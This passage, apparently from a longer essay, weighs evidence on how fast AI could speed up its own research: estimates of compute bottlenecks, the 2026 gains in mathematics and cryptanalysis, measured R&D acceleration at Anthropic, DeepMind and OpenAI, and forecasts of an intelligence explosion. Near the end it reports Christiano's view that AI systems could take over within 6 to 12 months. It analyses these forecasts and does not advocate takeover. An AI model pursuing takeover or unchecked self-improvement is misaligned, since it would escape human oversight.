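Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well researchers and computing power can replace each other in AI research. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. During this time, computing became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies responded by using much more computing per employee, the two are probably substitutes.

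Whitfill and Wu measured this with σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, labour can replace computing power and there is no cap. If it is below 1, there is a cap, and their model allows an explosion only if new ideas make further ideas so much easier to find that a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion without any AI. They consider this fairly implausible.

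Their first estimate of σ was 2.58, which would make a software explosion possible. They then counted experiments close to the size of the largest models instead of raw computing power, and the estimate fell to −0.10. As models grew, the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests that the companies could not do without the experiments. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers would not speed up progress unless the number of experiments also grew.

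The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as an experiment. The data also include only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. The 2024 estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite implies nine times as much for research as for final training runs, although it may define research differently. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the estimates if the true ratio stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu warn that if it changed over time, the estimate for large experiments "could be badly wrong".

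Cunningham and colleagues look for a quantity that companies could measure, rather than choosing between these models. They ask how much more productive AI research becomes when a model gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability. They calculate that each point must make research at least 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating with no increase in staff or chips.

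They put the actual figure at about 9% since the launch of AI coding agents. At that level, a gain of ten points would make research 2.4 times as productive, compared with four times at the threshold. They stress that the calculation is rough and that the figure has been rising. The calculation also relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them.

Even if the figure passes 15%, the acceleration may not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve some parts of training more than others, and some parts have little room for improvement. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, research can at most double its speed on that chip. Once such parts reach their limits, progress would depend on the parts that AI improves less.

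Data could be another bottleneck, since AI models have improved partly by training on more text. Forethought replies that software progress means reaching the same ability with less computing and less data, so a software explosion doesn't need a growing supply of data. This is true by definition, but it leaves open whether such progress can continue for long without new data to test ideas on.

More recent models haven't settled the dispute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines when AI labour can replace human labour in research, but explicitly leaves aside whether a shortage of computing power for experiments could prevent an explosion.

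### Mathematics as a test

If waiting for experiments is what slows research down, AI should speed up mathematics more than other fields. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse predicted rapid progress in mathematics and computer science, and less in particle physics and drug development, which need slow or expensive experiments.

Mathematics has sped up enormously. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, djbinder counted 32 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 through 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. The annualized rate was 16 times that record and about 70 times the average.

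These figures show how far a field can speed up when it has almost no waiting time. But the count covers results from many AI systems and attempts running in parallel, so it doesn't measure how fast any one chain of reasoning ran. Part of the jump may also be a one-off, because AI systems had just become able to solve problems that had accumulated over decades, and the remaining ones may be harder.

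Two cases from 2026 include how long the work took. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that even quantum computers should be unable to forge. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. The model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours.

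The other case is the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a longstanding open problem about how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026), a system from the startup Physical Superintelligence found the proof on the third day of a run.

At 2 GHz, 60 hours contain 4.3 × 10^14 cycles and three full days contain 5.2 × 10^14. Both results therefore took fewer sequential cycles than Yudkowsky's lower limit of 10^15, and each was on a problem that experts had struggled with for years. The chain of sequential computation behind an important discovery can be short enough to fit into a week.

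However, neither discovery made an AI more capable. A program can check a formal proof without any experiment, and cryptographers can check an attack by working through the mathematics. But an AI with an idea for a better training method usually has to train a model to find out whether it works. The new model may also be worse in ways that appear only at full size.

### Evidence from AI research in 2026

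The evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research differs between companies. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate.

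A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile unless much changed in those weeks. But Kavukcuoglu may have used the term loosely to mean any help AI gives in building its successors, which would be compatible with a steady pace.

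METR found a clear speed-up at Anthropic, estimating that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed 80% of the present acceleration to AI. According to Lorica, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when one includes models from other companies. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

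Outsiders can't fully check this finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The tests mostly have clear right answers, so progress on less well-defined work may have been slower.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

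labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times faster, while doubling both labour and chips makes it twice as fast. A company whose researchers become more productive with AI has good reason to give them more chips. After allowing for the extra chips, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

The correction matters for a takeoff on fixed hardware, because Anthropic's speed-up doesn't show how fast research would go without extra chips. Arguably, AI still deserves some credit for the effect of those chips, because it made them worth buying.

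In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published a different kind of evidence, the company's record of pretraining loss, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any further training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the results for 13 models on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code. On a logarithmic scale, the loss fell by 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 per year after that, about seven times faster.

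AI may not have caused the break. The commentator gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. On this account, a model from about March 2026 combined the results of two years of ordinary human research, and OpenAI then had spare computing power to keep scaling up rapidly. That would be a one-time gain, whereas a feedback loop should keep the loss falling quickly.

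Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Techkoll (2026) reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* that two broader indices of capability show no break in OpenAI's trend. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so an improvement in predicting text may not bring an equal improvement on long tasks.

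Even the largest of these estimates is far too small for a one-week takeoff. At twice the normal pace, ten years of progress take five years, and the pace would have to double about eight more times to fit that progress into a week. In mathematics, the number of major results has already much more than doubled. This is consistent with experiments holding AI research back but doesn't prove it, since AI may be better at mathematics than at choosing research projects.

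### Forecasts

Forecasters who account for waiting time tend to widen their estimates. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Davidson estimated that the step to full automation of cognitive tasks would take 0.8 to 12.5 years, but his model left out delays in training and deploying AI. After adjusting for these delays and other omissions, he raised the slow end to 20 years. He also lowered the fast end to 0.3 years to allow for sudden jumps in ability.

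He expected the next stage, from human-level AI to AI far beyond it, to take less than a year, mainly because he thought human-level AI would multiply the research effort on software more than tenfold. Software efficiency was already doubling about once a year. In 2025, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gave a roughly 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Compressing ten years of progress into one requires an average pace ten times the recent one, and compressing them into a week would require a pace about fifty times faster than that.

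Some forecasters shortened their timelines considerably in November 2026, largely because of METR's findings at Anthropic. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in its most aggressive model. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

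They reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027. Extending the productivity gains reported by staff gives mid-2028. Their full model, which includes AI's effect on its own progress, gives a median of February 2027 when they fit it to the 1.7-fold speed-up, and later dates when they also fit it to a smaller speed-up in May.

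A trend line includes the waits that slowed research in the past, but not bottlenecks that appear only when research goes much faster, such as a queue for chips after AI has multiplied the number of researchers a thousandfold. The shortest forecasts are therefore most vulnerable to underestimating W in the last stage, after AI has taken over the research.

They also forecast when AI will reach certain abilities, which isn't the same as how long a takeoff will last. If an AI that replaces the best researchers arrived in July 2027 and one that beats top experts at nearly everything arrived in December, the step between them would take five months, or about 2.6 × 10^16 cycles at 2 GHz. Further progress beyond human ability would take additional time.

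Christiano, who had argued in 2018 that AI would take over research gradually, also expects very rapid progress soon. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports Christiano's view that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, and Mowshowitz also lists many sceptics.
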